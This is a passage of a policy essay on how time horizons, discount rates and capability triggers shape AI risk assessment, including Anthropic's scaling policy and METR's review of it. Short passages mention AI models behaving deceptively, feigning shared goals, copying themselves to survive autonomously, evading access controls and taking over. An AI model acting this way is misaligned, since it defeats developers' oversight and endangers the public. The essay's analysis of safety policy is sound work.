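| 5 | 16.9% | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.0% |

Raising the rate from 1% to 7% cuts the best level of spending by about 30% if the danger is five years away, and by about 70% if it is twenty years away. In the first row, the choice of rate matters less than whether the risk is 0.5% or 1%.

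Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They list measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that the US government could fund for a decade for less than $400 billion. They judge that, together, the measures would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over that decade. On average, that would save about 181,500 American lives.

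At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume, to be cautious, that the government pays everything at once, that the benefit comes only after ten years, and that the discount rate is 7%:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost. The measures would fail the test only if the discount rate exceeded 12%, or nearly 10% if only people now alive count.

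The weak point is the estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the true reduction were below 0.062 points, the measures would fail the test on these cautious assumptions. Most of the money would also go to preventing pandemics, so the total doesn't show that each AI measure is worthwhile. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and at that price they would need to lower the risk by only about 1 in 65,000 to pass.

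Shulman and Thornley care about future generations, but don't think governments should base policy on the overwhelming importance of those generations. Voters would reject the sacrifices this could require, such as very high taxes or a halt to useful technologies. Shulman and Thornley also think the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so going further would reduce the risk by relatively little. Measures like refuges are the main exception, because they would save few people alive today but could let survivors rebuild. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for such measures, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

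### If the danger never ends

People who give later generations full weight often conclude that preventing extinction is worth vastly more than anything else. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this doesn't follow if the risk of extinction is high and stays high. The paper starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction, with no discounting for impatience or wealth.

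Humanity can expect to survive only four more full centuries if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Preventing extinction this century saves much less of the future when the risk is 20%, because another catastrophe will probably come soon afterwards.

Suppose a policy halves this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. If the risk is 20%, it falls by 10 percentage points, and survival to the end of the century is worth five centuries in total, including this one. If the risk is 2%, it falls by only one point, but survival is worth fifty. The policy has the same value in both worlds:

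0.10 × 5 = 0.01 × 50 = half a century

Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth less in the first world, the pessimist's, where it adds a twentieth of a century, than in the second, where it adds half a century.

The usual reply is that the risk may fall. Many people who give high estimates for this century think humanity is in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that ends once people learn to manage new technologies. Thorstad calculates how much it would be worth, if that is true, to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measuring the benefit in centuries of life at its present value.

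| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. People may become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would make the world hundreds of times safer. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

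The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad answers that most of the risk comes from technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. A reader of Thorstad's forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suspects that Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on assuming that safety research lowers risk fast enough.

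For AI, the most important version of the reply is McAleese's argument that a safe superintelligence would remove the remaining dangers. Thorstad sets this idea aside as too large for the paper. Someone who accepts the argument can believe both that AI risk is high and that preventing the catastrophe has enormous value. Those beliefs are hard to combine for someone who expects each new generation of AI to bring its own danger.

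The disagreement hardly matters at official discount rates. At a steady 3% a year, events more than a century from now make up only 5% of the value of the future, so it makes little difference whether the danger ends after two centuries or fifty centuries. The case for protecting people alive today doesn't depend on when the danger ends either, and Thorstad allows that some safety measures may be worth their cost for that protection alone.

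### When the rate changes the ranking

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A improves defences against AI-assisted attacks and will prevent an average of 1,000 deaths in 2036. Policy B pays for research on controlling superintelligence and will prevent an average of 3,000 deaths in the year superintelligence arrives. The table shows how many deaths prevented today would be worth as much as each policy, with two possible arrival dates for superintelligence.

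| Discount rate | A, in 2036 | B, if superintelligence arrives in 2066 | B, if it arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 905 | 2,015 | 2,610 |
| 3.5% | 709 | 758 | 1,853 |
| 5% | 614 | 426 | 1,515 |
| 7% | 508 | 200 | 1,163 |
| No discounting, cut-off after 2050 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

If superintelligence arrives in 2066, B is better at any discount rate below 3.7% and A is better at any rate above it. Some official rates are below 3.7% and others are above it, so two careful governments could make opposite choices from the same forecasts. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, A is better only at rates above 32%, which no government uses. Economists who disagree about the rate can then agree on the policy, and they would learn more by checking whether B prevents three times as many deaths than by debating the rate.

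Even when two harms would begin soon, the discount rate can affect which is more important to prevent if only one is permanent. Suppose two possible catastrophes would both happen in 2036. Extinction would destroy everything of value from then on, while a collapse would destroy just as much each year for 30 years, followed by a full recovery. At a discount rate of 1% a year, extinction is almost four times as bad as the collapse. At 7%, it is only 15% worse, because losses after 2066 count for so little. If a policy to prevent the collapse is twice as likely to succeed as one to prevent extinction, it is the better choice at any discount rate above about 2.3%.

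## Setting the period of a public risk assessment

The British government looks only two or five years ahead when it lists the most serious risks to the country, though it counts harms for up to 125 years when it appraises a project. Public risk assessments usually have a cut-off like the one for national risks, and the date chosen can determine whether AI ranks near the top or the bottom.

### From 30th place to 5th

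The World Economic Forum surveyed 1,302 leaders and experts in August and September 2025 for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. They came from many fields and were not specialists in AI. About 38% worked in business, 24% in academia and 10% in government, and more than half lived in Europe or North America.

Most respondents rated the likely severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum then ranked the risks by average score. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the biggest rise of any risk. In a separate question, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and AI came 8th.

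| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over 2 years | Severity over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and the like) | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Economic downturn | 6th | 11th | 24th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Biodiversity loss | 21st | 26th | 2nd |

Only the two severity rankings show the effect of changing the period, because the first column comes from a different kind of question. For 2026, each person could choose only one risk, and the votes were spread so thinly that 23 of the 33 risks got 2% or less. AI came 8th with 4%, or about 50 people. A small group of very worried people can push a risk up a list like that, but they have much less effect on an average of everyone's scores. The AI row is therefore not good evidence that people are worried about this year,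 relaxed about next year and worried again about 2036.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks so low over two years because respondents see the harm as distant, or because they count it under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If they count it elsewhere, the low rank doesn't mean that AI hardly matters before 2028. Misinformation ranks 2nd over two years and cyber insecurity 6th, and AI contributes to both. But those categories are also on the ten-year list, so overlap alone can't explain AI's rise to 5th over ten years. Respondents presumably also expect AI to do more harm of its own later.

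A risk's rank also depends on the scores of the other risks. When many risks have similar scores, a small change in one risk's score can move it many places. AI rose 25 places and biodiversity loss rose 24, but biodiversity loss had the largest increase in average severity score of any risk. The rankings are good evidence that respondents worry more about AI over ten years than over two, but they are a poor measure of the size of that difference.

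AI sometimes ranks high even over a two-year period. In another of the Forum's surveys, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in Germany, second in Ghana and third in Indonesia.

These results are ratings of each risk's "likely impact", not probabilities. A respondent who was sure of a moderate harm and one who saw a small chance of an enormous harm could both have answered 4.

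### Five years and 24 AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries for probabilities of harm from AI in the period to September 2030. The survey, run between September and November 2025, was a *Delphi study*, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because it was short enough for the experts to draw on visible trends, but long enough to allow for sudden jumps in what AI can do or how people use it.

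For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% if governments and companies took no new precautions. The average was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, both averages fell to 12%, but the average for every one of the 24 risks was still at least 5%.

These figures look far worse than the forecasts in the 2022 tournament, where the median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. Most of the gap probably comes from differing definitions of catastrophe. The period can't explain it, because both sets of estimates end in 2030.

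In the tournament, about 800 million people had to die. In the Delphi study, any one of these was enough:

- more than 1 million deaths
- more than $100 billion in financial losses
- harm on the scale of a civilisation to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy

A loss of $100 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of the world's yearly output and can occur without any deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. If an expert added up losses over the whole five years, $20 billion a year would be enough to reach the new threshold.

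The Delphi study also had different participants from the tournament, and its figures are means, while the tournament's are medians. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk in the Delphi study. All of them said they had expertise in the risk they rated, and Saeri and colleagues note that such people may be especially worried about their own subject.

The experts gave one probability for all the kinds of harm together, including deaths, financial losses and damaged institutions. "A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030" therefore doesn't mean a 10% chance of mass death, and nobody can work out how much of the 10% comes from each kind of harm.

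Readers can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks to get an overall risk. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a total, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

### Comparing 10% with yearly safety limits

Saeri and colleagues write that many systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, makes this the first of three lessons for policy. To check the comparison, we have to convert the figure, because safety limits for other industries usually cover a year or an hour:

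1 − 0.9^(1/5) = 2.1% a year

Regulators set much lower limits for nuclear plants and aircraft. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. *Affirmative safety* (2024) explains that reactor designers in the United States must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Aviation regulators allow a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to once in 114,155 plane-years.

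| Limit | Chance per year | 2.1% a year as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plant, "unacceptable" above | 0.01% | 210 |
| British nuclear plant, "broadly acceptable" below | 0.0001% | 21,000 |
| American reactor, core damage | 0.01% | 210 |
| Aircraft, catastrophic failure | 0.0009% | 2,400 |

The aviation figure comes from dividing a billion hours by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes the plane never lands. A plane that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to fly a billion hours, so its yearly limit is even lower.

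A bigger problem is that each limit applies to one plant or one plane, while the experts' 10% applies to the whole world. If each of the world's roughly 400 power reactors had exactly a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of core damage, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 4% a year. That is nearly twice the AI figure, whereas the limit for a single reactor is 1/210 of it.

The harms aren't the same, though. Core damage ruins a reactor but may not kill anyone, while a million deaths would be far worse than any nuclear or aviation accident so far. A 2.1% yearly chance of a million deaths would be far above what these regulators accept. It is much less clear that they would reject a 2.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, since hurricanes have caused losses of that size several times this century. The word "intolerable" is reasonable for some of what the experts had in mind, but we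 can't tell from the survey how much.

The 2.1% is also an average. If the yearly risk doubled every year and still came to 10% over the five years, it would be about 0.3% in the first year and 5% in the last. An official who checked the first year's risk against a yearly limit of 1% would find it within the limit.

A limit on the probability of harm from AI can sound strict if people forget the period it covers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of a developer that allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over five years, this limit would permit a 41% chance of at least one such incident. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly use capability triggers, which the next section covers, instead of limits on the probability of harm.

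### Two periods on one British chart

The British government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on July 14. It is the public version of a classified assessment, and emergency planners and businesses use it to prepare. For accidents and natural hazards, officials estimate the chance of the event happening in the next five years. For terrorism, cyberattacks and other malicious acts, they estimate the chance over two years. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains that the period is shorter because malicious threats "can change much more quickly".

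Officials then put both kinds of risk on the same chart, which has five bands for likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. This makes attacks look less likely than accidents that happen just as often. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years, at a steady rate. An accident with that chance belongs in the 5–25% band, but an attack is assessed over two years, when its chance is about 4%, so it goes in the 1–5% band. The distinction is especially awkward for AI, because the same system might cause the same damage through a malfunction or in the hands of a criminal.

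If threats change quickly, officials have good reason to distrust a five-year forecast of attacks and to revise their estimates often. But that isn't a reason to treat an attack in the third year as less important. Officials could assess every risk over five years and give a wider range of estimates for attacks.

The chart covers *acute risks*, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. AI itself is not on the chart because the government classes it as a *chronic risk*, a continuous problem that weakens the economy, security or way of life over many years. Officials do consider how AI could make acute risks worse, for example by automating cyberattacks.

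The UK government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The analysis covers 26 risks but gives no probabilities, which the government considers less useful for such long-lasting and connected problems. For AI, it describes a "short-term" future with more disinformation and easier access for criminals, and "longer-term" uncertainty about jobs and an arms race between countries, but it dates neither period. The most definite periods are in a planning exercise in which organisations imagine the effects of a scenario after 2–3 years, then 3–5 years, then 5–20.

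Dividing the risks this way works well for gradual job losses, but not for a sudden AI disaster. In February 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government keeps all risks under review and pointed to its treatment of AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* doesn't discuss loss of control, so his answer didn't make clear where the government publicly assesses that danger.

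### Thirty years in the United States

American law sets a much longer period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires a report to Congress with expert estimates of "cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years". The estimates must cover likelihood and consequences separately. The first report was due within a year of the Act, and another is due every ten years after that.

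Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) for the Department of Homeland Security. It examines AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For some natural hazards, a 30-year estimate can be calculated from how often they occur. The largest volcanic eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years, so the chance of one in the next 30 years is about 0.2%. Willis and colleagues give no number for AI. They call the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on people's decisions about safety and use, and because there is little evidence or rigorous modelling.

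Congress also asked in the Act whether each risk will rise or fall over the next decade, the longest period in any of these assessments. Willis and colleagues conclude that catastrophic risk as a whole will probably rise, but they could not determine with any confidence how much the risk from AI will change, which is the least definite answer about AI in these assessments.

Willis and colleagues could have quoted the 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2050, which cover roughly the right period. The AI experts' median forecast for a global catastrophe from AI was about seven times the superforecasters', which gives some support to RAND's caution. But if officials publish no number, Congress can't compare the risk from AI with the risk from volcanoes, and nobody in 2033 will be able to tell whether the experts have become more worried.

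Under the Act's schedule, the next report is due in December 2033. That may be soon enough for supervolcanoes, but not for AI, because a single new model doubled METR's record for task length in spring 2026. The length of the period and the time between reports are separate choices, so officials could look 30 years ahead in a report they update every year.

### The case for a short period

Experts can use more of what they already know when the period is short. Saeri and colleagues' experts could look at current fraud and cyberattacks and the latest models, and ask what five more years might add. Someone estimating the risk for 2056 has to imagine most of the technology first.

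Officials can also check the Delphi estimates in 2030. Added together, the experts' probabilities imply that, on average, at least 2.5 of the 24 risks will have catastrophic outcomes by then if nobody takes new precautions. If none of them do, the experts were probably too pessimistic. The check will be rough because governments may well take precautions, the risks may be correlated, and people will argue about whether damage to democracy was on the scale of a civilisation.

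Short periods also keep attention on people being harmed now. Saeri and colleagues note that privacy violations, discrimination and deepfake fraud already hurt people every day. In the World Economic Forum's survey, no economic risk made the top ten over ten years, and economic downturn fell from 11th to 24th. A finance minister who read only the ten-year list might neglect a recession that could put people out of work next year.

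### The case for a long period

Some precautions take longer than five years. Suppose a government could build a more secure power grid in eight years, and the grid would then resist AI-assisted attacks for decades. A five-year assessment would include the cost of the grid but none of its benefit. If officials repeat the same five-year assessment every year, they may keep rejecting the project until it can no longer be finished before an attack.

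A long period also captures slow harms, such as job losses and growing dependence on AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may favour security threats, because a million deaths in an attack are easier to picture than a gradual social change. Slow risks can rank higher over a longer period. Environmental risks, for example, take two of the top ten places in the Forum's two-year ranking and five in its ten-year ranking.

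The argument from slow preparation is weaker when nobody knows what to prepare for. Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to and recover from each of the other five threats, such as food stockpiles for nuclear war and evacuation plans for asteroids. They list none for AI because they are too uncertain about how a disaster would happen. Preparing for consequences instead of causes partly solves this problem. The British government keeps stockpiles and response teams that it can use in many emergencies, and a hospital needs backup power whether a storm or an AI system has cut off the electricity.

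Officials can get most of the advantages of both short and long periods by asking the same experts for the probability of catastrophe, defined the same way each time, over two, five and thirty years. The longest period should at least cover the time it takes to build the slowest precaution under consideration, plus some years in which it would be useful. The power grid takes eight years to build, so a ten-year assessment would count only two years of the protection it provides.

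## Writing safety rules with dates or capability triggers

Once officials or companies have assessed the risk from AI, they have to decide when their safety rules should apply. They can set a date for a rule to start, end or come up for review, or they can use a *capability trigger*, which brings the rule into force when AI reaches a stated ability.

Suppose a government wants AI companies to stop foreign spies from stealing any model that could help design a biological weapon. A dated rule would require every large company to have the necessary security by January 2030. A trigger would instead require a company to have it before storing such a model. If the first such model appears in January 2028, the dated rule leaves it exposed for two years. If none appears until 2040, companies pay for ten years of security they didn't need. The trigger avoids both mistakes, but only if somebody notices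 in time what the model can do and the company has the security ready.

### If-then commitments

AI companies began publishing rules with capability triggers in late 2023. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, calls such rules *if-then commitments*, a term he credits to another paper. Under these rules, if a model has a certain ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it delays development or release if they aren't ready.

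Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and the model would give them a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. A company could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it. It could store the model only if terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it.

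People who disagree about when a dangerous AI ability will arrive can support the same commitment to have protections in place once it does. Those who expect it soon can support the commitment because protections would follow soon, and those who think it will never arrive can accept a rule that they expect to require little more than testing. But a company still needs a forecast to plan its work. Karnofsky imagines a company that expects the dangerous ability "in N years" and concludes that it must hire enough people to have the protections ready by then.

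Karnofsky also warns that these commitments work best when a few distinct disasters can be prevented in advance, and less well for harm that builds up through many small incidents.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work. The fourth concerns AI that automates research, including AI research, because that could make all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

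Anthropic will treat the fourth threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling is relative to progress before AI contributed much to the research, including the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models.

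Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic uses the example of *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. If both normally triple in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which tests will determine whether it has reached the threshold, so its staff weigh several kinds of evidence and argue for a conclusion. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also relied on judgement, since it allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the existing thresholds.

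Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems
- test its models systematically for dangerous goals and behaviour
- improve its own search for ways around its safeguards
- publish the results, with a review by at least one outside expert

Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which every leading developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. It promises to delay development until it can make such an argument, but only if it has a highly capable model, or will "imminently" have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" develop one. A separate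 promise covers the case where every competitor that will soon develop such a model has strong safety measures.

The original commitment was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may be right, but Anthropic now has to forecast its rivals' progress as well as its own, and it doesn't specify how many months "imminently" or "soon" means.

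### Meeting a threshold in advance

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall speed of its research, not on what it had seen current models do. The day before, the company had written that it did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both documents and points out that both can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

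METR had published its own findings five days before the announcement, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. They compared progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

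| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The threshold of 2 falls inside all three ranges, so we can't tell from these figures whether progress has doubled. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the rest of the case is.

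Others think Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days before the company's announcement, Cotra (2026) reached that conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's public report and Anthropic's policy. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The word "expect" in the policy makes part of the trigger a forecast, but Anthropic doesn't specify the period it covers. On a literal reading, anyone who thinks AI will *ever* double the pace of progress should declare the threshold met today. Anthropic presumably means something much sooner, but a company looking six months ahead could reach a different answer from one looking five years ahead. The November statement has no date either, so nobody can later say the expectation was wrong.

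A better wording would be "at least a 50% chance that the pace will double within the next 12 months". People could then compare the company's forecasts with what happened, and two companies using the same rule would be answering the same question.

There are good reasons to act on a forecast instead of waiting for proof. A year's progress takes a year to observe, and by the time the overall pace has doubled, AI may already have sped up the research by far more than that. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, training methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' normal improvement in one.

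Cotra calculates that if research work and computing power for experiments matter equally, making methods improve two to three times as fast without extra computing power takes four to nine times as much research work. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because new improvements get harder to find. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. A rule that waits for overall progress to double would therefore give a late warning.

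But acting on a forecast works only if the forecast is good enough. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone relying on that forecast would not have declared the threshold met.

A declaration based on future models may also have less effect than one based on current models. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report redacts important information and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic declares the threshold met only because of models it expects to build, this requirement doesn't clearly apply to any model it already has.

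### Dates in the EU and California

GovAI says that laws have also drawn on company frameworks like Anthropic's, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it define levels of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level their models have reached so far. A regulator can compare this estimate with the company's plans for safeguards, and can later check whether the company reached a higher level sooner than it estimated.

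SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Developers can still use capability triggers in these frameworks, and the annual review is a chance to correct a badly chosen one. But if the pace of AI progress has doubled, a year between reviews brings as much change as two years did before.

### How long a risk report stays current

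Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and precautions on a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The latest report may therefore be describing the company as it was seven months ago by the time the next one comes out. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, those seven months would contain as much progress as 14 months used to.

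The August 2026 report shows how quickly a report can become outdated. Its coverage date was July 15, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out was before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. By the time METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on November 5, the information was 113 days old and Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 followed within days.

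Anthropic partly makes up for this with updates between reports. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both kinds of update help only if Anthropic recognises that capabilities or risks have increased.

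Parts of a report can go out of date at different times. A main claim in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A new model could make that false in a day. A description of how the company controls access to its models may stay accurate for much longer, though a more capable model might find a way around the controls. For each important claim, a report could list what would make that claim out of date, such as a new model, a change in security or a certain test score.

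Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a numerical limit of this kind. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to models after their main training. At 9-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months:

ln(4) / ln(9) = 0.63 years

At 81-fold growth, reaching the compute limit takes 3.8 months. Unlike a fixed six-month limit, the compute limit would therefore require more frequent assessments as progress sped up.

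### How dated rules and triggers fail

Fast AI progress can outpace a rule tied to dates, but very frequent deadlines can also do harm. Anthropic originally required full assessments every three months. It lengthened the interval in 2024 because teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of making the tests more thorough. Monthly reports would be more current, but staff might repeat the same weak analysis in each one.

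Capability triggers can fail when tests miss a change in capability. If every new model scores close to the maximum, a test can't distinguish a large improvement from a small one. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

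Asking staff how much AI helps them isn't a reliable substitute. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and found that Anthropic's employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report added that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

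If they had, the announcement in November came almost four months after the coverage date. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters very little in practice, yet it can decide whether a company has met a threshold. One solution is to publish the estimate with its range and start the first precautions well before the best estimate reaches 2. Anthropic similarly writes in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding precautions might be sensible.

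A company can also change a trigger as its models approach it. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines triggers people might have written in 2020, such as AI behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and the post argues that companies should now pause as if they had made those commitments.

Anthropic has changed its triggers several times. In 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more tests rather than automatic safeguards. In July 2026 it clarified that the research threshold would not be met if AI were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. For example, if research would have slowed to half its pace without AI, and AI kept it at the old pace, the trigger would not apply even though AI was doubling the speed of research.

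Companies may have good reasons for such changes. Anthropic concluded that the early forms of self-copying it had in mind didn't require the stronger safeguards, and that steady progress gives less reason to expect an acceleration. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company weakened a trigger because it proved too cautious or because it was inconvenient. If an independent body had to approve any weakening of a trigger, the company could still correct mistakes.

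Even a perfect test is of little use if it leaves no time to prepare. In the discussion of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a critic calls if-then commitments a plan to "race to the brink" and hope people can stop when they get there. Karnofsky's answer is to begin precautions when tests show that the ability is near, which leaves a buffer. The difficulty is choosing the size of the buffer.

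### Setting a margin

Suppose a company needs nine months to build a safeguard and tests its models every three months. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level the day after a test, and nobody notices for three months. The warning level must therefore be at least 12 months of progress below the dangerous level.

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and the company needs *t* years to notice the warning and build the safeguard, the margin is:

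margin = gᵗ

With the two growth rates in Anthropic's example, the company needs these margins:

| Time to notice and build | Effective compute grows 9-fold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7× | 3× |
| 6 months | 3× | 9× |
| 12 months | 9× | 81× |
| 24 months | 81× | 6,561× |

At the old pace, the company should start building when its models are within a factor of 9 of the dangerous level. If the pace doubles, it should start when they are within a factor of 81.

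Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer in effective compute, equal to about 9.8 months of progress at the old pace and 4.9 months at the new one. The company needs nine months, but after a three-month gap between tests it would have 6.8 months left at the old pace and 1.9 at the new one.

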